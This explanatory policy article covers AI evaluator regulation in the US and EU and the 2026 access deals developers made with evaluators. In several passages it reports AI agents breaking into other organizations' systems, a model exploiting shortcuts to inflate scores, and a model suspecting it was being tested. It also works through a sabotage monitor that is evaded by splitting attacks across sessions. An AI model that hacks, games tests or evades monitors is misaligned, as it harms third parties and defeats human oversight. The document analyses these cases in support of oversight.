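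The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license on finding that the IVO has lost its independence, departed materially from its plan, failed in its duties or let its methods become obsolete. An IVO also loses its license if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it shows that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

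This exception encourages IVOs to write down weaknesses, because doing so protects them. It may also lead them to write long defensive lists in which a serious warning is hard to find. Revocation is a credible threat only if other IVOs can take over the work. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

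A careless IVO risks little beyond losing its license. Section 5(q) protects it from lawsuits over harm from a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed, if it held a license at the time. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence, so a company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack couldn't sue the IVO. An IVO that followed its legal duties and the applicable regulations has not committed willful misconduct. The bill also sets no fine for an IVO that knowingly misrepresents its findings.

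Without immunity, one judgment could bankrupt a small non-profit that had done competent work, because the harms in question start at 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Perhaps only large firms with extensive insurance would then apply. But the bill protects negligent evaluators as fully as careful ones. A cap on damages would have limited evaluators' liability while keeping some pressure on them to be careful.

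### What the states require

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of whether frontier developers comply with the state's safeguards. Broadband Breakfast reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in negotiations over the law. Their involvement probably made it easier to pass and to follow, but it also means that two of the companies to be audited helped shape the rules.

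In California, SB 53 requires transparency but no audit, so a large developer that used no outside evaluators complies by reporting that.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9, 2026, although some commentary has described SB 813 as a failed bill. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) and CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* all reported the signing, and Xinhua and CBS cited the governor's office.

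Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 makes a developer hire an auditor, so the CBS headline is misleading. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme under which the state designates IVOs. AB 1405 creates a register, and from January 1, 2029, only auditors on it may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI developer or user needs to comply with state law. An evaluator who tests whether a model can help make a weapon, without reference to any California rule, may therefore not need to register.

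AB 1405's rules on independence are in some ways more specific than the federal bill's. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors must decline work if any financial, business, employment or other interest could reasonably impair their objectivity. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years.

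The client still chooses the auditor and, in an ordinary commercial arrangement, pays for the work. Under one of the laws, an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability for harm, which gives the company a reason to commission an audit and to want a favorable one.

On September 18, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. Mondaq reported that the order also raises the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier companies. An expert group will recommend how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, so California could later require embedded evaluators but does not do so now.

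New York's RAISE Act requires safety disclosures and incident reports and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It doesn't require an audit, so it doesn't provide for appointing or paying an evaluator. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to WXXI News in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Connecticut is piloting independent verification organizations (IVOs).

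| Law | Must a developer have an outside review? | Who may carry it out | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | An independent auditor | Audits begin in 2028 |
| California SB 53 | No | Anyone the developer chooses to use | Signed in 2025 |
| California SB 813 | No | IVOs designated by the state | Signed in September 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | No | Auditors on the state register | Signed in September 2026; registration compulsory from 2029 unless the state brings the date forward |
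| New York RAISE Act | No | No reviewer required | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Connecticut's IVO pilot | No | IVOs | Pilot |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Yes, for the two upper tiers | An auditor the developer picks; for the top tier, also a licensed IVO | Not passed |

State regulators who doubt a redacted report in 2026 therefore won't have an annual audit that has already tested it. Illinois regulators will be the first to have one, and it will cover only compliance.

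### The White House Accord and OpenAI's position

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A regulator could remind a company of its promise to use an external auditor but could not fine it for breaking the promise.

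On the day Newsom signed the two California bills, OpenAI announced its support for both and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements, Xinhua reported. Capability-based requirements would depend on what a model can do, unlike the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act.

OpenAI's support for the Californian laws is limited evidence that it would accept compulsory audits, because those laws regulate auditors and don't force OpenAI to hire one. A company can also favor compulsory audits and still want to choose the auditor, as the FRONTIER Act would allow. The Illinois law will compel an audit, so OpenAI's part in negotiating it is better evidence that the company would accept such a duty. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has called the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states with matching laws could set a national standard before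 Congress does.

### The dispute over state laws

The FRONTIER Act would add federal rules and replace the states' rules. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure of catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as targets. States could still protect children, enforce general laws and regulate how businesses use AI.

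The case for a single national rule is that overlapping rules waste effort. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's auditor laws, arguing that the state was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. This worry is reasonable for audits because evaluators are scarce, and a developer that needs three slightly different audits uses three times as many of their hours without necessarily becoming safer.

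One drawback of replacing the state laws is timing. Section 9 would apply as soon as the bill became law, because it has no separate starting date. The first federal audit wouldn't be due for another year, and the first IVO assessment would come even later. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, Illinois could lose its audit before the federal one had begun. The word "new" might preserve existing state laws, but the sponsors' summary suggests it wouldn't.

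The loss would also be permanent unless Congress acted again, because the FRONTIER Act as introduced has no time limit. An earlier and broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared with the state laws in June, had a three-year limit. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, complained that states would be unable to respond to new risks for those three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". His objection applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act.

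One possible compromise is "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. Trahan proposed this on November 19, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would protect a state that wanted, for example, to choose the evaluators itself. Companies would lose some of the uniformity they want, since they would have to meet the federal standard and any higher state standard. Lawyers would also have to decide which laws count as stronger. For example, it is unclear whether an annual audit by an evaluator the state picks is stricter than a six-monthly audit by an IVO the developer picks.

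### Whether Congress will act

LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on July 23. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, thought outside auditing could move quickly because both the large developers and safety advocates supported it.

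The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, which changed the bill's prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and independent verification. It would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people. By late November she had published an outline but no bill text, so nobody could yet check whether her version corrects section 4(c)(5) or changes who chooses the IVO.

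Another Democrat, Ted Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, is drafting a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure that would also leave stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, so sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because a Republican president would still have to sign it.

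## What the European Union can demand

The European Union has most of the powers that American regulators lack. Its AI Act, a 2024 law, lets the European Commission demand documents from developers, test their models with evaluators the Commission chooses, and fine developers that refuse. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, gained these powers on August 2, 2026. By early December it had sent requests for information but had not announced an evaluation.

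The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, whatever the company's revenue. This threshold is a tenth of California's. A developer based outside the EU has the same duties if it places its model on the EU market.

The AI Act covers safety reports only briefly. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow as one way to show that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign.

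ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described outside testing of very capable models as a duty under the Act. Her description goes further than the text. The Act requires developers to evaluate their models and try to break them, but its list of documents refers to "internal and/or external" testing. Meta could therefore argue that testing by its own staff is enough.

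### What a developer files

A developer that has signed the code must send the AI Office a model report by the time it places the model on the European market. Under the rules that Samwald and colleagues drafted, the report describes the model's design, training, abilities and expected uses. It must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. It must also give the relevant test results and explain how the developer ran and scored each test. For each test, the developer must include at least five samples of inputs and outputs, or more if the AI Office asks, chosen at random so that the developer can't pick the most reassuring ones.

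The AI Office receives the model report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. A developer acting in good faith may file up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model. Developers must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

The public may get much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The hypothetical developer with the sabotage monitor might publish the 93% detection rate and omit the 37%, but the AI Office would have both figures.

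The duty to file begins when a model reaches the market, so a model that a company uses only internally may have no European report.

### The developer's own evaluator

The code also requires developers that sign it to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. The developer finds and appoints the evaluator and negotiates the terms. No official approves the choice, but the developer must explain it in the model report and include any available report from the evaluator, subject to confidentiality.

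An evaluator needs significant expertise in the danger it is testing for, experience in testing models, and adequate information security. It must also agree to protect any trade secrets it sees. The expertise can be academic or professional, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The code doesn't limit how often a developer may rehire the same evaluator.

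A developer may skip outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the code's full process. The developer makes this comparison itself, using benchmark scores and any known differences in design that might raise the risk. The exception spares scarce evaluators from retesting minor updates, but benchmarks can miss an increase in capability, as the easier virology test did with OpenAI's o3.

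A developer is also excused if it can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code sets no minimum fee or terms for the call, so a developer could advertise a job that no good evaluator would take. But it must justify the exception in its report, and the AI Office could ask to see the advertisement and the replies.

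### Requests for information

If the model report leaves doubts, the AI Office usually starts by talking to the developer. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says formal powers are for cases where the dialogues aren't enough.

*Article 91* of the Act gives the European Commission the formal power to request the documents the Act requires a developer to draw up, or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the developer complies. This wording probably covers test logs, contracts with evaluators, and voluntary documents such as Anthropic's risk reports, which the FRONTIER Act might not reach. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines for false or incomplete answers.

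A scientific panel supports the AI Office. *Article 68* requires the panel's members to have expertise in AI and to be independent of every AI provider. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer if the panel needs it for its work. It can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, which may lead to an evaluation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the panel is already at work, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

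### Evaluations ordered by the Commission

*Article 92* of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance, if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. An investigation of systemic risks doesn't require a failed information request first, so the AI Office could start testing sooner when the danger is urgent. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

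The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10. The Commission must specify the access it wants and the deadline. It can ask for source code, the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the developer doesn't learn the test questions.

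The AI Office can use its own staff, or the Commission can appoint independent experts. The Commission may choose these experts through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, or through public procurement. It can also directly appoint members of the scientific panel as experts.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has worked for the Commission before. None of these factors automatically disqualifies an expert under the regulation. Applying them strictly could exclude many of the most experienced evaluators, because they have learned the work under contracts with developers, but applying them loosely would let a company's regular evaluator check that company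 again on the Commission's behalf.

The developer can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may end an appointment because of an objection only if the developer "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

| | Outside test under the code | Expert test under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to hold it | The developer, following the code | The AI Office, after consulting the AI Board |
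| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer | The Commission |
| Who pays | Normally the developer | Presumably the Commission, since the regulation doesn't charge the developer |
| Who sets the access | The developer, which must make it adequate | The Commission |

### Secrecy

Giving the Commission the full text doesn't make it public. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, to request only data they strictly need, and to delete it once they no longer need it. The experts have the same duties, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them.

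In formal proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can ask a company to justify each claim of confidentiality and to describe each redacted item. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret when there is an "overriding interest", after giving the company at least a week to object.

The implementing regulation has no rule on publishing evaluation results. The Commission could test a model, find a serious weakness and settle the matter with the developer without the public learning what it found.

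### Fines and orders

The Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any developer with a turnover above €500 million. The fines of up to 7% mentioned in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* are for other violations of the Act.

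The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request properly, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores an order to fix a problem. Breaking the voluntary code is not by itself grounds for a fine. If a signatory had no valid excuse for not hiring an outside evaluator, the Commission would still have to show that the developer had broken the Act, for example by assessing its risks inadequately.

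The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. These powers include the intermediate remedies missing from the FRONTIER Act as introduced. In urgent cases, the Commission can block a model from the market before opening proceedings if the evidence appears at first sight to show a breach.

### From a filed report to an evaluation

Suppose the invented developer has a turnover of €4 billion and sells its coding agents in Europe with the same sabotage monitor. On March 1, it releases a new model and files its full report. The AI Office reads that the monitor caught only 11 of the 30 sabotage attempts that an agent split across two sessions, and that the fix will take ten weeks.

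The AI Office begins with a compliance dialogue. In mid-May the developer reports that the fix is in place and that the monitor now catches 27 of 30 split attempts, or 90%. The AI Office doubts this, so the Commission requests the test logs under Article 91. The logs show that every attempt in the new test was again split across two sessions. Nobody tested attempts split across three or four, so no document can show whether the monitor would catch them.

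After consulting the AI Board, the AI Office decides to evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission orders the developer to provide access by July 15 to the model, the monitor and the servers they run on, with logging switched off. The developer might respond that the monitor isn't part of the model. The Commission could point out that the regulation covers hosting infrastructure and employee-level access, but no court has ruled on this.

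The Commission picks an expert from its standing list. The developer objects because the expert worked for a rival eight months earlier, and the Commission chooses someone else to avoid a dispute. The new expert makes 100 attempts, each split across four sessions, and the monitor catches 20.

The Commission can now order the developer to fix the monitor or restrict the agents. To fine the developer as well, it must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The maximum fine is 3% of €4 billion, or €120 million. The developer could have faced the same maximum fine for refusing to let the expert in.

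By this point the model has been on sale for nearly five months. The AI Office had an early warning from the full report, but the law doesn't require the Office to approve a model before release.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, which can't be right because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on August 26.

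The Commission sent safety questions to some of the most advanced developers, asking how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The often-quoted figure of more than 30 companies refers to a separate set of questions about copyright and training data.

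Mätzler notes that the AI Office titled the document "Simple request for information". Euractiv reported that a company risks a fine only if it also ignores a second request, but Articles 91 and 101 make no such distinction. The Commission could remove the doubt by stating in each request that an answer is compulsory.

The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents broke into other organizations' systems during tests. Both companies had briefed the Commission before the incidents became public. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported in October that the AI Office found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. On November 6, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen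 told ECO that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

It isn't settled whether the Act covers these incidents. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, say current rules don't apply to research, testing or development, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The research and testing exemption is a weaker defense for a developer whose model is already on sale, because the Commission can then ask whether the developer's risk assessment was good enough.

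Legal power also doesn't guarantee timely access. The same article reported that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of US export control orders, and an unnamed EU official admitted that this could happen again. A fine would do little to shorten such a delay, since the developer can't lawfully hand over what its government forbids it to export.

In early December, Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission might open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission said it had sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies. An investigation wouldn't by itself bring in an outside evaluator, because the Commission could base a fine on documents alone and would have to decide separately to test the models.

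## Giving evaluators the unredacted material

An evaluator with a complete safety report may still be unable to see the logs behind the reported tests, question the engineer who ran them, or publish the flaws it finds. The European Commission can impose many of these terms of access and publication, while the FRONTIER Act would leave several of them to the developer. In 2026, developers and evaluators mostly settled the terms by contract, and their argument over who would control the results became public that autumn.

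### Documents, logs, models and staff

METR (2025) received three kinds of private evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report: existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The existing materials are probably the most reliable, because staff wrote them for their own use.

A contract should list kinds of material rather than specific documents, because an evaluator can't name a document it doesn't know exists. In the invented sabotage monitor case, a request for "the monitor evaluation report" might produce only the overall detection rate of 93%, while a request for the results of every monitor test since January would also produce the 37% figure.

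Logs matter because a score alone can mislead. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives two examples. METR's tests first suggested that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after people read the runs and threw out the successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly, but an evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed that in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test.

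The evaluator also needs the right versions of the model. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final version and a "railfree" one, along with the model's raw reasoning. Some problems may require earlier versions. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final version could not have caught problems like this, because they arose much earlier in development. To find such problems, evaluators need checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and information about how the company uses its models internally.

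The current contracts differ most in access to staff. Apollo can suggest names for OpenAI's list of approved interviewees. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the station that none of OpenAI's outside assessors can read its internal Slack messages, and that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An engineer who is worried about a weak monitor is unlikely to mention it to evaluators if the company will hear about the conversation first.

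Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

### Three levels of access

The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which they believe match the three standards the code mentions.

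| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator enters prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also sees some internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | "The state of the art" |
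| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator sees all the internals and can retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result | "More innovative" processes |

Time is the third aspect of access in this scheme. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some assessments last more than 20 business days. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model and repeat those that give odd results. Charnock and colleagues expect better access to reduce both missed and exaggerated dangers.

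The levels are useful shorthand for a regulator writing an order, but they were designed for testing what a model can do. An evaluator with full white-box access could inspect every weight in the invented developer's model and still not know whether the developer's monitor covers the build servers. A review of an unredacted safety report may need comprehensive documents but only modest access to the model. The contract should therefore specify model access, information and time separately.

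### Trading access for data and computing power

When a developer refuses some kind of access, an evaluator might be able to ask for something else instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this with simulated auditors. Each auditor was a "probe", a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task on other models.

The researchers varied how much access, data and computing power a probe had. They first gave it only the model's output, then the raw scores behind that output, and then the activity of the model's hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. They measured data by the number of queries and computing power by the number of parameters in the probe. They tried several probe designs and kept the best score for each combination of resources. If a probe with little access and many queries scores as well as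 one with deep access and few queries, an auditor can substitute one resource for the other.

| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Data and computing power, more than access |
| Detect whether the developer reported the model's real response or its response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access, especially to early hidden layers |
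| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to a first hidden layer; data and computing power helped modestly |

The fairness task measures the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries give a better estimate of each average, so it makes sense that the number of queries mattered more than access to the model's internals.

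In the second task, the developer may be tampering with the evidence, so it is closer to the position of a regulator who distrusts a developer. More queries may only produce more answers that the developer could have altered. An evaluator who assumes the developer is honest may therefore need much less access than one who has to check.

Deeper access didn't always help with kinds of lies that weren't in the probe's training data, though more computing power did. This is a reason not to assume that AL3 is always better than AL2.

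These results are not enough to set the terms of a real review. Most of the audited models were tiny, and the probes were trained on examples with known answers, which a real auditor often lacks. "Computing power" meant the size of the probe, not the computation needed to run AI agents for days. The probes also give only a lower bound, because a better method might do more with the same resources. Most importantly, Goyal and colleagues left varying the documents or logs for later work, so nobody can yet say how many extra queries would make up for a missing test log.

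### Where evaluators read and what they take away

Developers have good reasons to control this material. Charnock and colleagues point out that an outsider can use word probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture. An evaluator who can retrain a model and study its filters learns how to defeat them. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but leaks can't be reversed, and a small non-profit holding several competing developers' secrets would be an obvious target.

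Reading on site deals with much of this. Other industries use document rooms, escorts, accounts that expire automatically, and records of every file a visitor opens. Anthropic gave METR's staff company laptops and office space, and OpenAI is providing devices and a temporary workspace for Transluce, another non-profit evaluator.

Some of these precautions can damage the review. A complete record of an evaluator's activity includes its test questions, so the developer's security staff should hold the record and keep it from the team under review. Reuters reported that the companies and evaluators had discussed having employees observe embedded teams. An observer could stop someone from copying source code but would also make private interviews impossible.

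Evaluators must be allowed to take notes and save their results so they can defend their conclusions later. A sealed archive of these records at the developer's site, which neither side could change alone, would keep confidential material on the premises and still allow later checks.

Contracts can also restrict where evaluators work next. OpenAI's rules for its assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). A developer mainly wants to keep evaluators from joining a rival, but the public has as much reason to worry about an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company under review. The waiting period should therefore cover both kinds of job. It should be short and apply only to people who saw the secrets, because a long ban on a whole organization would leave few evaluators.

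### The dispute over publication

Letting evaluators read the material on-site doesn't settle what they may publish when a fact is both a trade secret and important to safety. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

In September, the companies seemed to concede the point. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access", and his company agreed that they should have "editorial independence". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI published seven principles for assessors on September 22, one of which gives developers time to fix problems before publication.

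Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter the same month: independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

In private talks, however, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved beyond that point by October 8.

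Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was seeking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. That was looser than its practice in June, when METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol carried a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it.

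A developer's right to redact secrets can be close to a right to approve the report. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" means everything that isn't already public, an embedded evaluator needs consent to publish nearly all its evidence. The definition of "confidential" can therefore matter more than a promise of editorial independence.

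Anthropic had meanwhile named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, said that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. When Anthropic announced this, outsiders could not judge whether Faculty would be free enough to earn that trust.

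### Agreements signed by December 2026

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15, a day after METR publicly proposed private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about limits on access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* explained that Anthropic is building three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. METR is in the third tier, which gives it similar publication rights and almost the same access as an employee.

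SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards. This gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying the company that decides whether to promote it. A trial period is reasonable for an untested evaluator, but SecureBio had already published a review of the previous report.

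On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are best known.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
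| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents |
| Main exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds as infeasible, insecure or proprietary | Further requests that OpenAI declines |
| Developer's control over publication | Narrowly defined redactions; no veto | Redaction of confidential information, including evidence | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
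| Evaluator's answer to a redaction | Can question it in public | Can explain how it affects the conclusions | Can say that it affected the conclusions, and appeal to a board committee |

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators placing permanent examiners in large banks. The comparison is too generous, because bank examiners answer to a regulator with legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. The exclusion for legally privileged information could also grow, because a company that has its lawyers run an incident investigation may be able to claim privilege over the findings.

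Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious limit, since a company may use its most capable models internally for months before releasing them. But OpenAI agreed that the complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

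According to the newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo has agreed not to publish what OpenAI employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This unusual rule protects OpenAI from rumors and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company suppress something an employee knows to be true. Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement.

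Thezvi also notes that none of the four OpenAI assessments audits the company's compliance with its own safety commitments. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Narrow access can still be productive, and a well-chosen target can matter more than broad access. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found new vulnerabilities.

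On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, which might prevent a firm conclusion. Apollo had already disclosed in November that its access was limited, so the article may describe those limits rather than new ones.

### A workable set of terms

A regulator that orders or approves a review could start from the terms below. They combine the better parts of the existing agreements with some additions, and the deadlines are suggestions.

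1. The contract lists the kinds of documents, logs, models and checkpoints the evaluator will see. The evaluator can ask for more, the developer answers within five working days, and the public report lists any refusals.
2. The evaluator may speak privately to any employee who is willing. The developer may correct factual errors afterwards but may not punish anyone for talking.
3. Sensitive material stays on the developer's premises and devices. The evaluator keeps its notes and results in a sealed archive there.
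4. The people who saw trade secrets wait six months before working for the developer or a rival.
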